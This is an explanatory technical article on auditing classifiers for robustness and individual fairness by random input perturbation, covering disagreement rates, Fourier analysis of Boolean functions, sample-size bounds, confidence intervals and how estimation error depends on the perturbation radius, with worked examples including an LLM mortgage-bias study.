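# Estimating classifier robustness and individual fairness by random input perturbation, and how the error depends on the perturbation radius

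## What a random perturbation test measures

A random perturbation test estimates how often a small change to an input alters a classifier's decision. A classifier is any program that sorts inputs into categories, such as approve and reject. The tester copies an input with small random changes, submits both versions and notes whether the two labels differ. The estimate is the fraction of pairs with different labels, taken over many inputs. Some auditors use the test to assess robustness, or whether noise or clerical error could overturn decisions, while others use it to assess fairness, or whether similar people get similar decisions.

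An auditor can test whether a lender's software bases a mortgage decision on race without knowing how the software works. The auditor takes a rejected application, changes the applicant's race from Black to white, leaves the income, loan amount, credit score and every other field alone, and resubmits it. If the software now approves the application, the decision depended on race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports this experiment on large language models. *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, a set of slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues on the same study, describes the design. The researchers made six versions of each of 1,000 real applications, combining two races with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790), and submitted all 6,000 to GPT-4 Turbo. Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 52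 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. The researchers chose underwriting as a test bed and don't expect lenders to hand it to an off-the-shelf chat model.

An auditor can try every version of a file when there are only six, but a file with 20 yes-or-no fields has 2²⁰ versions, a little over a million. No auditor can query the classifier on all of them for every applicant, so auditors test a random sample.

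### The test as a procedure

The auditor has black-box access, meaning that they can only send the system inputs and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts this with white-box access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, which allows far more scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks black-box access as the weakest kind of access to a trained model and the least that an auditor should have. Black-box access is enough for a perturbation test. The auditor picks the inputs, including ones that have never occurred in practice, and the same procedure works on a decision tree or a neural network. In the strictest setting, the auditor receives only a label, without a score or probability. Each query consists of one input sent and one label received.

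The auditor also needs a rule for making the copies, the perturbation mechanism. For binary features the usual rule reverses each feature independently with a flip probability δ, somewhere between 0 and 1/2. For numerical features the rule may add Gaussian noise, or pick a random point in a ball around the original. Write h for the classifier, x for an input and y for its perturbed copy. The quantity of interest is the disagreement rate,

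D = Pr[h(x) ≠ h(y)],

where the probability runs over both the draw of x and the random changes. Theoretical computer scientists know a special case of it as noise sensitivity: x is a uniformly random string of n bits and each bit flips with probability δ. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2019), in *Approximating the noise sensitivity of a monotone Boolean function*, credit the first explicit definition to Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (1999), in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation*.

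The uniform perturbation estimator turns the definition into four steps:

1. Draw an input x at random from the population under audit.
2. Make a copy y with the perturbation mechanism.
3. Query the classifier on x and on y. Write down 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree.
4. Do this for m fresh pairs and report the average.

The whole run takes 2m queries. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan call the procedure standard sampling. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) call it Uniform in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, where they propose a rival method. The expected value of the reported average is exactly D for the population and mechanism the auditor used. How far a single run's average is from D depends on m, but increasing m doesn't reduce the error caused by a population or mechanism that doesn't match the real one.

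None of the four steps uses the true label. This makes the test easier to run, since the auditor doesn't have to find out which applicants would have repaid, but it also means that software that rejects everybody has a disagreement rate of zero. Some definitions of robustness do use the true label. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), for example, counts the neighbours of an input whose predicted label differs from the true label, so an input that the model misclassifies counts as a failure even if its predicted label never changes.

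### How often, or whether at all

Suppose the lender's software uses two yes-or-no features, sufficient income and a clean repayment history, and approves an applicant only if both are "yes". Suppose also that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. With δ = 0.1, an applicant with both features loses approval if either one flips, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. An applicant with exactly one gains approval with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and an applicant with neither gains it with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The disagreement rate is the average over the four kinds, (0.19 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01)/4 = 0.095.

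That figure describes average-case robustness, which is how often random changes flip the label. Worst-case robustness, which most of the literature calls adversarial robustness, concerns whether any permitted change flips it. If one feature may change, the label can flip for three of the four kinds of applicant, all except those with neither feature. The rule therefore fails the worst-case test for 75% of applicants, while random changes flip its label 9.5% of the time.

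Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, compare two points that both count as non-robust under the worst-case standard because each has a flip nearby. The model classifies 99% of the region around the first point correctly but only 1% around the second, so random changes find flips far more often near the second. They also point out that the worst-case verdict follows from the average-case number, since a flip exists whenever the consistent fraction of the region is below one. But this requires the exact fraction, not an estimate. Suppose software approves every combination of 20 binary features except one. The rejected record and its 20 one-step neighbours all fail the worst-case standard, yet the disagreement rate under uniformly random inputs is below two in a million for any δ. An auditor who checks 1,000 pairs will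 almost certainly find no flips.

The gap between worst-case and random robustness gets very wide when there are many numerical features. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, observes that state-of-the-art classifiers are vulnerable to worst-case changes but relatively robust to random noise. Suppose a linear classifier labels an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which is 3,072 numbers, and the image lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary. A change barely longer than 1, aimed straight at the boundary, flips the label. A random change is spread over 3,072 directions, so typically only about 1/55 of its length lies along the line to the boundary. Gaussian noise of typical length 20 flips this label only about three times in a thousand, according to the formula that Han and colleagues give for linear two-class models.

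The right standard depends on who is changing the input. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) ties the worst-case view to malicious settings and security studies. An attacker searches for a flip, so it matters even if random noise rarely causes it. *PRBench* (2025) argues for the average-case view because many applications only need the risk of a flip to stay below some threshold. This view suits a lender worried about typing errors.

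### Every pair, or a random pair

Individual fairness began as a demand of the worst-case kind. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a metric d(x, y) that states how dissimilar two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike up to 1. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the metric, and they want it public. The classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and the requirement is

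distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair x, y.

When the only outcomes are approval and rejection, and distributions are compared by statistical distance, the left side is the gap between the two people's chances of approval. If one applicant has an 80% chance and another is at distance 0.05, the second must have a chance between 75% and 85%. For a deterministic classifier the gap can only be 0 or 1, so every pair at a distance below 1 must get the same label. A hard cut-off will usually break that rule somewhere, which is a good reason for the definition to use randomised classifiers. Auditors of ordinary classifiers tend to drop the graded metric. They count two people as similar if their records lie within some fixed distance, then look for similar people with different labels.

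The larger departure is to require similar treatment for a random pair of similar people instead of every such pair. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that a sample cannot contain enough information to guarantee the rule for all pairs, because the auditor may never have drawn the pair that violates it. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, add that a classifier can satisfy the rule on its training set and break it in the population. Their relaxed version requires a random pair of similar people to be treated similarly, except with a small probability of error. Ajarra and colleagues also relax the rule this way, defining a classifier's individual fairness discrepancy as a disagreement rate.

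The average doesn't show which people the disagreements affect. If changing the race field alters the decisions for 1% of 10,000 applicants, race determined the outcome for 100 people. The rate is 1% whether those people are scattered through the population or are all poor applicants from one town. Under the original definition of individual fairness, with a metric that treats race as irrelevant, each of the 100 is a violation. Disagreements could realistically be concentrated in one group. Bowen and colleagues found an approval gap between white and Black applicants of 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low ones.

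Direction disappears as well. Suppose that changing "Black" to "white" turns 5% of files from rejection to approval and another 5% from approval to rejection. The disagreement rate is 10% and the gap in approval rates is zero. In the other direction there is a firm inequality: across matched pairs, the gap can never exceed the disagreement rate. A gap of 8.5 points therefore means that at least 8.5% of the pairs got different recommendations. (With a language model some of these may come from the randomness of its own output, since even identical files can get different answers.)

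A third loss is that the test can miss unequal treatment of similar real people. Its random pairs mostly match a real person with an invented one, and the perturbation mechanism determines which invented people are common. Two real applicants may be alike in every way that matters to a loan but differ in a combination of fields that the mechanism almost never changes together. If the classifier treats them differently, this barely affects the test's estimate.

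The test can still show that a deterministic classifier breaks the rule that every pair of records the metric treats as alike must get the same output, since a single disagreement is enough to disprove it. Finding no disagreements does not prove that the rule holds.

### One estimator, different features

Robustness and individual fairness audits follow the same four steps and differ only in step 2. In a robustness audit, any feature may change, because noise can affect any of them. In a fairness audit, the auditor perturbs only features that should not matter, or so few features that the two records still describe similar people. Ajarra and colleagues describe the two properties as differing only in l, the number of features that may flip. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) starts from fairness and connects robustness to it by treating robustness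 as a property of two groups, the original inputs and a "ghost group" of perturbed copies.

Which features to perturb is a moral and legal question that the estimator cannot settle. Someone with half the income is not a similar mortgage applicant, so changing the income field belongs in a robustness audit but probably not in a fairness audit. When Bowen and colleagues removed the explicit race field and signalled race through applicants' names or cities, the disparities persisted. An auditor who flips only the race field can therefore miss disparities that arise through proxies such as names.

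### Radius and error

The perturbation radius is how far the copy may move from the input, and people use the phrase for at least three different numbers.

The flip probability δ sets only the average perturbation radius, and individual copies can be nearer or farther. With 20 binary features and δ = 0.05, a copy differs from its original in one feature on average, but about 36% of copies are identical to the original and about 2% differ in four or more features. Much of the mathematical literature instead uses the correlation ρ = 1 − 2δ, which falls as δ rises. The copy is identical to the original at ρ = 1 and unrelated to it at ρ = 0.

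Every randomly perturbed copy differs from its original in at most l features.

For numerical inputs, the radius is the size r of a ball around the original input (many papers write γ). The ball is enough to define the worst-case question, but the average-case question also needs a probability distribution inside the ball, which *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) includes in its definition. Uniform draws from the ball and draws that cluster near its centre can give quite different rates at the same r. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, but Han and colleagues note that in high dimensions it lands close to a sphere of radius σ√d, where σ is the noise per feature and d is the number of features. For the 3,072-number image, σ = 0.1 therefore corresponds to an r of about 5.5. Instead of fixing the radius, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015)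 fixes a high probability that the label survives and reports the largest radius at which random points still keep the label with that probability.

Error can be absolute or relative. The absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the true disagreement rate, and the relative error is that distance divided by the true rate. An estimate of 0.03 for a true rate of 0.02 has an absolute error of 0.01 and a relative error of 50%. An estimate of 0.41 for a true rate of 0.40 has the same absolute error but a relative error of 2.5%. Ajarra and colleagues guarantee an estimate within an absolute distance ε of the true rate, except with failure probability η (which they write as δ), while Rubinfeld and Vasilyan guarantee one within a factor of 1 ± ε. The relative guarantee is much harder to meet when the true rate is small.

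### The disagreement rate as a sum

For binary features there is an exact formula that links the disagreement rate to δ. It comes from the Fourier analysis of Boolean functions, and O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, develops it from scratch. Code each feature as +1 or −1, and the two labels likewise. Any classifier on n such features is then a sum of products of features, each with a numerical weight. For the lender's rule, with +1 for "yes" and for approval,

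h(x) = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

Putting in the four possible inputs confirms it: the sum is +1 when both features are +1, and −1 otherwise. In general

h(x) = Σ ĥ(S) χ_S(x),

where S runs over all sets of features, χ_S(x) is the product of the features in S (for the empty set it is 1), and the weight ĥ(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. When all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, ĥ(S) is the average of h(x)χ_S(x), that is, the correlation between the label and the product. The coefficient of the empty set is the average label. For the lender it is −½, because a quarter of applicants get +1 and three quarters get −1.

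The squares of the coefficients sum to 1, which is Parseval's identity. Multiplying χ_S by χ_T cancels any feature in both sets, because its square is 1, and leaves the product of the features in exactly one of the sets. If S and T differ, this product is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so it averages to zero. The identity follows from squaring h(x) and its expansion and averaging both over all inputs. The average of h(x)² is 1 because the label is always +1 or −1, and the average of the squared expansion is Σ ĥ(S)² because every cross term averages to zero. Each of the lender's four coefficients contributes ¼ to this sum.

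The disagreement rate takes three more steps.

The product h(x)h(y) is +1 when the labels agree and −1 when they differ, so its average is 1 − 2D, where D is the probability that the labels differ. This average is the noise stability of the classifier.

Second, we expand both factors and average each term χ_S(x)χ_T(y). If S and T differ, some feature belongs to only one of the two sets, and its value is equally likely to be +1 or −1 regardless of the other features, so the term averages to zero. If S = T, the term is a product of factors xᵢyᵢ, one for each feature in S. Each factor is +1 with probability 1 − δ and −1 with probability δ, so its average is 1 − 2δ. The features flip independently, so the averages multiply, and the noise stability is Σ (1 − 2δ)^|S| ĥ(S)², where |S| is the number of features in S.

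Third, solve for D and replace the 1 by the sum of the squares:

D = ½ Σ (1 − (1 − 2δ)^|S|) ĥ(S)².

For the lender this is δ − δ²/2, which equals 0.095 at δ = 0.1, matching the direct count. The derivation assumes that features are uniform and independent, and skewed features need a different expansion. D is also easy to confuse with the noise stability. Ajarra and colleagues define robustness as a disagreement rate but give its Fourier form as Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S)², which is the stability. At ρ = 1, where every copy equals its original, that sum is 1, but the disagreement rate is 0.

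In a fairness audit where only the features in some set A may flip, the exponent |S| in the formula becomes the number of features that S shares with A, because the other features contribute factors of 1. If A holds only the race field and the auditor flips it every time, D is the sum of ĥ(S)² over all sets S that contain race. O'Donnell calls this quantity the influence of the feature.

As δ goes from 0 to 1/2, the factor 1 − 2δ falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier of every squared coefficient in the formula rises, except that of the empty set, which stays at zero. The disagreement rate therefore rises with δ for every classifier that is not constant, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan state as a lemma. The rate reaches its maximum at δ = 1/2, where it equals ½(1 − ĥ(∅)²) and so can't exceed 1/2. If the classifier approves a fraction p of all inputs, this maximum equals 2p(1 − p), the chance that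 two unrelated records get different labels. The lender approves a quarter of applicants, so its maximum rate is 3/8.

How fast a classifier's disagreement rate rises towards its maximum as δ grows depends on the size of the feature sets that carry its weight. At δ = 0.05, a classifier with all its weight on single features gives an input and its perturbed copy different labels 5% of the time. With all the weight on sets of ten features, the rate is about 33%, which is half of 1 − 0.9¹⁰. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm called a sequence of classifiers with more and more features noise sensitive if, for any fixed δ > 0, the original's label gives no information about the copy's label in the limit. They proved that this happens exactly when, for every fixed k, the sum of the squared coefficients on non-empty sets of up to k features tends to zero.

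## Three small classifiers with known answers

Some classifiers are small enough that we can work out their disagreement rates by hand. For these, we can calculate exactly how far off the uniform perturbation estimator typically is at each flip probability δ. All features in this section are binary, independent and equally likely to take either value.

The simplest classifier uses one feature, such as a clean repayment history, and approves exactly the applicants who have it. Its label changes exactly when that feature flips, which happens with probability δ, so its disagreement rate is δ regardless of how many other features there are.

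A majority vote looks at three features, say sufficient income, a clean history and low debt, and approves anyone with at least two of them. O'Donnell (2021), a later version of the same textbook, gives its expansion:

h(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The squared coefficients of the single features add up to ¾, and the product of all three contributes the remaining ¼. With ρ = 1 − 2δ, the disagreement rate is

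D = ½(1 − ¾ρ − ¼ρ³).

Direct counting gives the same polynomial. Averaged over all inputs, the vote changes half the time when exactly one feature flips, half the time when exactly two flip, and always when all three flip. Weighting these rates by the probabilities of one, two and three flips gives 1.5δ(1 − δ) + δ³.

The parity classifier approves a file if an even number of its ten features are "no". This rule is unrealistic for lending, but it is a useful extreme because any single flip reverses the decision. Two flips cancel out, so the label changes when an odd number of features flip, which happens with probability ½(1 − ρ¹⁰).

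Each of these classifiers is balanced, meaning that it approves half of all inputs. Among balanced classifiers on ten features, the one-feature rule has the lowest disagreement rate at every δ and the parity has the highest. This follows from the Fourier formula because a balanced classifier has no weight on the empty set, so all its weight is on sets of one to ten features.

### How the error changes with the flip probability

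Give each pair a score Z, equal to 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. The mean of Z is D. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z and also has mean D, so the variance of one score is D − D², or D(1 − D). The estimate is the average of m independent scores. Their sum has variance mD(1 − D), and dividing the sum by m divides the variance by m². Therefore

variance = D(1 − D)/m, and standard error = √(D(1 − D)/m).

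The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. When m is large and D isn't close to 0 or 1, about two runs in three land within one standard error of the truth and about 19 in 20 within two. For the majority vote with 1,000 pairs, which cost 2,000 queries, the figures are:

| Flip probability δ | Disagreement rate | Standard error | Standard error ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|---|
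| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0038 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.0081 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.297 | 0.0144 | 4.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.0158 | 3.2% |

As δ grows, the absolute error grows and the relative error shrinks. The standard error, √(D(1 − D)/m), rises with D until it reaches its maximum of 1/(2√m) at D = ½. The relative error, √((1 − D)/(Dm)), falls as D rises.

When δ is small, copies rarely differ from the original in more than one feature, so D is close to δ times the total influence I, which is the average number of features whose reversal alone would change the label. I is 1 for the one-feature rule, 1.5 for the majority vote and 10 for the parity. The standard error is about √(δI/m) and the relative error is about 1/√(δIm), so cutting δ to a quarter of its value halves the standard error and doubles the relative error.

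The flip probability δ affects sampling error only through the disagreement rate D. At δ = 0.05 and 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.0069 (14% of D) for the one-feature rule and 0.0148 (4.6% of D) for the parity, which is close to the maximum possible. The parity at δ = 0.0076 has the same disagreement rate as the majority vote at δ = 0.05, so both have the same sampling error.

The number of features doesn't appear in the formula either. Han and colleagues note that the error of random sampling shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, regardless of dimension. Even so, they needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image before their estimates for two image classifiers stabilized. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard error is at most 0.005.

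The absolute error can also fall as perturbations get larger, because D exceeds ½ in some audits. Suppose an auditor reverses the race field in every file and the software bases its decisions on race alone. The two decisions differ in every pair, so D is 1 and the standard error is zero. With independent flips, uniform inputs and δ up to ½, D never exceeds ½ and the absolute error only rises.

Which error matters depends on the auditor's decision. With 1,000 pairs, an auditor can easily confirm that a true rate of 1.5% is below a limit of 10%. But even with 1,000 pairs for each version, the auditor cannot reliably detect that a software update lowered the rate from 1.5% to 1%, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 percentage points, as large as the difference itself.

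### How many pairs to draw

The standard error depends on the unknown D, so an auditor planning a test needs a guarantee that covers every possible rate. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. For m independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true mean by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to the failure probability η and solving for m gives

m = ln(2/η)/(2ε²).

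For ε = η = 0.05 this is 738 pairs, or 1,476 queries. Getting within 0.01 instead takes 25 times as many.

The inequality applies to any scores between 0 and 1, but disagreement scores are always exactly 0 or 1, so their total follows a binomial distribution and the auditor needs fewer pairs. *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters* (Chen, 2007) calculates the smallest sample that works for every rate. Chen proved that the chance of success is always lowest at one of a finite list of rates, so a computer can check those instead of infinitely many. For ε = η = 0.05 the answer is 391 pairs, little more than half of Hoeffding's figure. The usual normal approximation gives about 385, which is slightly too few, while a guarantee based on the variance alone requires 2,000.

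After the run, the auditor can report an exact binomial interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have probability η/2. Its upper end is the rate at which a count as low, or lower, would have probability η/2. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026), a paper on simplified physical models, writes both ends as quantiles of the Beta distribution. For X disagreements in m pairs they are

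B⁻¹(η/2; X, m − X + 1) and B⁻¹(1 − η/2; X + 1, m − X),

and the interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − η for every m.

The exact 95% interval improves most on Hoeffding's when disagreements are rare. With 15 disagreements in 1,000 pairs, the exact interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 points on either side, so it only shows that the rate is below 5.8%. With 300 disagreements, the two intervals are much closer, at about 27% to 33% (exact) and 26% to 34% (Hoeffding).

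The normal approximation is least reliable at small rates. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control software, rejects it for safety work because its intervals miss the true rate too often when that rate is near 0 or 1. For the majority vote at δ = 0.01, a run of 100 pairs has a 22% chance of showing no disagreements. The estimated rate and its standard error are then both zero, so the nominal 95% interval contains only zero. The interval therefore misses the true rate in at least 22% of runs.

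The exact interval still gives an upper limit when no labels differ. If about 3,000 pairs produce no disagreement, the rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, since m = ln(1/η)/ε pairs suffice. The one-sided Hoeffding bound would need about 1.5 million pairs for the same guarantee. The lower limit stays at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same limitation in tests where no harmful outputs appeared.

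An auditor who wants relative accuracy faces a different cost. Setting the relative standard error equal to ε and solving for m gives

m = (1 − D)/(Dε²),

or about 1/(Dε²) when D is small. Romano and Ciuonzo (2013), in *Minimum-Variance Importance-Sampling Bernoulli Estimator for Fast Simulation of Linear Block Codes*, put it as a rule of thumb: a relative error of 10% takes about 100 divided by the rate. This amounts to waiting for about 100 disagreements. For the majority vote, that level of accuracy takes 100 pairs at δ = 0.5, 237 at δ = 0.25 and about 6,600 at δ = 0.01. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan give the same 1/(Dε²) cost for standard sampling and show that, for arbitrary classifiers, no method improves on it by more than a constant factor.

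Hoeffding's inequality is inefficient here because guaranteeing a relative error of ε means guaranteeing an absolute error of Dε, which takes a sample size proportional to 1/(Dε)². *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables* (2014) calls an algorithm with this sample size extravagant when the rate is small. For the majority vote at δ = 0.01, with a 10% relative error and a 5% failure probability, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 836,000 pairs, while the normal approximation gives an estimate of about 25,500.

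Both formulas need D, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. The way around this is to fix the number of disagreements and let the number of pairs vary. Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, found a version in which the relative error has the same distribution whatever the true rate:

1. Choose k, the number of disagreements to wait for, from ε and η.
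2. For each pair tested, draw a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
3. Stop at the k-th disagreement and report k − 1 divided by the total of the waiting times.

*Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) gives k = 661 for a relative error of at most 10% with 99% probability. The average number of pairs is k/D, so the majority vote needs about 1,300 pairs at δ = 0.5 and 44,500 at δ = 0.01. The paper also adds a two-stage method that saves the most when the rate is near 1. At a rate of ½ and the same accuracy, it saves about 5%.

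A constant classifier never produces a disagreement, so this procedure would never stop. Romano and Ciuonzo set a maximum sample size in their simulations for this sort of reason. Another option is Chen's mixed criterion, which accepts an estimate within either an absolute or a relative margin of error, for instance 0.001 or 10%, so the auditor doesn't need relative accuracy at rates too small to matter.

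### Several copies of one input

The estimator queries each original input once and compares its label with the label of one perturbed copy. An auditor could instead compare the original's label with the labels of several copies. Six queries allow three comparisons with one copy per input, or five comparisons if all the copies come from one input. But copies of one input provide little information about other inputs.

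Let q(x) be the probability that a random copy of x gets a different label from x. The average of q(x) over all inputs is D. The variance D(1 − D) of a single score splits into two parts:

- the between-input part B, which is the variance of q(x) across inputs;
- the within-input part W, which is the average of q(x)(1 − q(x)).

With N inputs and C copies of each, the estimate has variance (B + W/C)/N and requires N(1 + C) queries. Extra copies reduce only the within-input term, W/C.

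For the majority vote at δ = 0.25, a quarter of files have three identical answers, and their label changes only if at least two features flip, which has probability 0.156. The other three quarters are split two to one, and their label changes with probability 0.344. So B = ¼ × ¾ × (0.344 − 0.156)² ≈ 0.0066 and W ≈ 0.2021. Their sum is 0.2087, which matches D(1 − D).

With 1,000 queries and one copy per input, the auditor tests 500 inputs and the standard error is √(0.2087/500), about 0.020. With five copies per input, the same 1,000 queries cover only 166 inputs, but the standard error falls to √((0.0066 + 0.2021/5)/166), about 0.017. Matching that with single copies would take almost 1,500 queries. The standard error rises to 0.019 with 20 copies per input and to 0.024 with 50, which is worse than with one.

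The best number of copies is √(W/B), or about 5.5 here. It minimizes the variance times the number of queries, (1 + C)(B + W/C) = B + W + CB + W/C, because the last two terms have their smallest sum when they are equal. This product is never below B + W and equals 2(B + W) with a single copy, so extra copies can save at most half the queries.

Both parts follow from the Fourier coefficients. O'Donnell defines a noise operator that replaces the label of x by the average label of its random copies, and shows that it multiplies each coefficient ĥ(S) by ρ^|S|. If Stab(ρ) is the noise stability at correlation ρ, this gives

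B = ¼(Stab(ρ²) − Stab(ρ)²) and W = ¼(1 − Stab(ρ²)).

For the one-feature rule and the parity, Stab(ρ²) equals Stab(ρ)², so B is zero and every input has the same chance of a changed label. The most efficient design would therefore spend all 999 remaining queries on copies of a single file, but an auditor could safely choose it only if they already knew the classifier.

The opposite case is probably more common in practice. Suppose 2% of inputs lie so close to the boundary that half their copies change label, and the other 98% never change. Then D is 1%, B is 0.0049 and W is 0.0050, so one copy per input is best. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, describe a similar pattern in trained networks, where a small group of fragile inputs accounts for most of the average risk. They found that one copy per input was often accurate enough. However,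 their measure compares each copy with the true label, so it requires no query on the original input. A copy of a new input then takes no more queries than another copy of an old one, so single copies are never the worse choice. They can be worse for the disagreement rate, which does require a query on each original. An auditor can choose the number of copies by estimating B and W in a small pilot run with at least two copies per input.

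The exact binomial interval also requires independent trials, as *CORE-RL* stresses, and comparing five copies with the same original does not give five independent trials. Treating the 830 comparisons in the majority example as independent understates the standard error by about 6%. In the example with 2% fragile inputs, the same mistake with five copies understates it by more than 40%.

Hoeffding's inequality remains valid if the auditor treats each input's average over its copies as one score. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), which tests coding agents on randomly altered tasks, notes that the inequality only needs scores between 0 and 1. The margin then depends only on the number of inputs and the confidence level. At 95% confidence it is 0.061 for 500 inputs with one copy each and 0.105 for 166 inputs with five copies each,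 even though the second design has the smaller standard error. The same paper mentions empirical Bernstein bounds, which use the observed variance and could reduce this difference in a large sample.

### Using draws from one flip probability at another

An auditor who has paid for a batch of pairs at one flip probability, δ₀, may want the disagreement rate at another, δ, without further queries. Importance sampling appears to offer this. The auditor multiplies each score by a weight, which states how much more likely the copy would have been at δ than at δ₀. If k of the n features changed, the weight is

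(δ/δ₀)^k × ((1 − δ)/(1 − δ₀))^(n − k).

The weighted average has the right expected value. Romano and Ciuonzo use this method on error-correcting codes, where decoding failures may be very rare. They simulate a channel with a different bit-flip probability, chosen to make failures more frequent, and use the weights to correct for the change.

Moving from a small δ₀ to a large δ fails because of the variance, which depends on the average squared weight. A single feature flips with probability δ₀ and then contributes (δ/δ₀)². Otherwise it contributes ((1 − δ)/(1 − δ₀))². The average is δ²/δ₀ + (1 − δ)²/(1 − δ₀), and since the features flip independently, the average squared weight for n features is

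[δ²/δ₀ + (1 − δ)²/(1 − δ₀)]ⁿ.

For δ₀ = 0.05 and δ = 0.25, the bracket is 1.842. With 20 features, the average squared weight is about 200,000, although the average weight is 1. If the classifier takes a majority vote on three of the 20 features, 1,000 reweighted pairs estimate the rate with a standard error of about 11, even though the rate cannot exceed ½. With 1,000 fresh pairs drawn at δ = 0.25, the standard error would be 0.0144.

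The small perturbations rarely produce the copies that matter at the larger flip probability. At δ = 0.25, 59% of copies differ from the original in five or more of the 20 features. At δ = 0.05, only 0.26% do, so a batch of 1,000 contains two or three such copies, which must represent more than half of the target distribution. About 97% of the average squared weight comes from copies with ten or more changed features, which essentially never occur at δ = 0.05. The weights in the batch therefore vary far less than the formula implies, so the auditor may not notice a problem, and the estimate will usually be too low.

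Reweighting from a large δ to a small one is safer but isn't always worthwhile. From δ₀ = 0.25 to δ = 0.05 with 20 features, the average squared weight is about 48. For a majority vote on a file with only three features, reweighting gives about a quarter of the variance of fresh draws. With 17 irrelevant features added, it gives about nine times the variance of fresh draws, because flips of the irrelevant features still affect the weights.

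The small-δ batch gives a rough bound on the rate at larger δ. Noise stability is a convex function of ρ (an exercise in O'Donnell), so the disagreement rate rises more and more slowly as δ grows, and multiplying δ by five multiplies the rate by at most five. The majority vote's rate of 0.071 at δ = 0.05 therefore puts its rate at δ = 0.25 between 0.071 and 0.357, and the true value is 0.297.

An auditor who wants the whole curve should plan for it before querying. One way is to choose the number of changed features directly. If D_k is the disagreement rate when exactly k randomly chosen features change, then for every δ

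D = Σ (n choose k) δ^k (1 − δ)^(n − k) D_k,

where k runs from 1 to n. With 20 features, estimates of D₁ to D₁₀ cover 99.6% of the copies that occur at δ = 0.25, and a larger share at any smaller δ. The auditor can reuse each original's label for all ten, at a cost of 11 queries per input instead of 20. The errors at different flip probabilities are then correlated, so an unlucky draw of inputs can shift the whole curve up or down.

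## A skewed feature: error that more samples cannot remove

The examples so far assume that every feature is equally likely to take either value. Real features are often skewed, and then the choice of perturbation mechanism can matter more than the number of pairs. Suppose 90% of applicants have a clean repayment history, and the lender's software approves exactly those applicants. The auditor could perturb this feature in either of two ways:

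- A flip reverses the feature with probability δ.
- A redraw replaces the feature, with probability 2δ, by a fresh value from the real distribution, which is "clean" 90% of the time.

Flipping a balanced feature with probability δ is the same as redrawing it with probability 2δ, since a fresh value equals the old one half the time. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024) defines the standard noise on balanced features by redrawing, where each feature keeps its value with probability ρ = 1 − 2δ and otherwise takes a new random one. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* extends the definition to skewed features by redrawing each from its own distribution.

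For the repayment history, the disagreement rate depends on the mechanism. With flips it is δ, as for the balanced one-feature rule. A redraw changes the label only if the old and new values differ, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the rate with redraws is 2δ × 0.18 = 0.36δ.

| Flip probability δ | Rate with flips | Rate with redraws | Gap | Standard error of flips, 1,000 pairs |
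|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.016 |

An auditor who wants the redraw rate but uses flips gets an estimate with a bias of 0.64δ. At δ = 0.25, the target is 0.09, but even a million pairs would only bring the estimate to within about 0.001 of 0.25. The bias exceeds the standard error from 47 pairs onwards at δ = 0.05, and from eight pairs onwards at δ = 0.25. Relative sampling error falls as δ grows, but the bias is 178% of the target at every δ.

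The general formula is short. Code the feature as +1 and −1 and let a be its mean, which is 0.8 here. The feature is +1 with probability (1 + a)/2 and −1 with probability (1 − a)/2, so an old and a fresh value differ with probability

2 × (1 + a)/2 × (1 − a)/2 = (1 − a²)/2.

Multiplying by 2δ gives a rate of (1 − a²)δ for redraws. Flips give δ, so the gap is a²δ.

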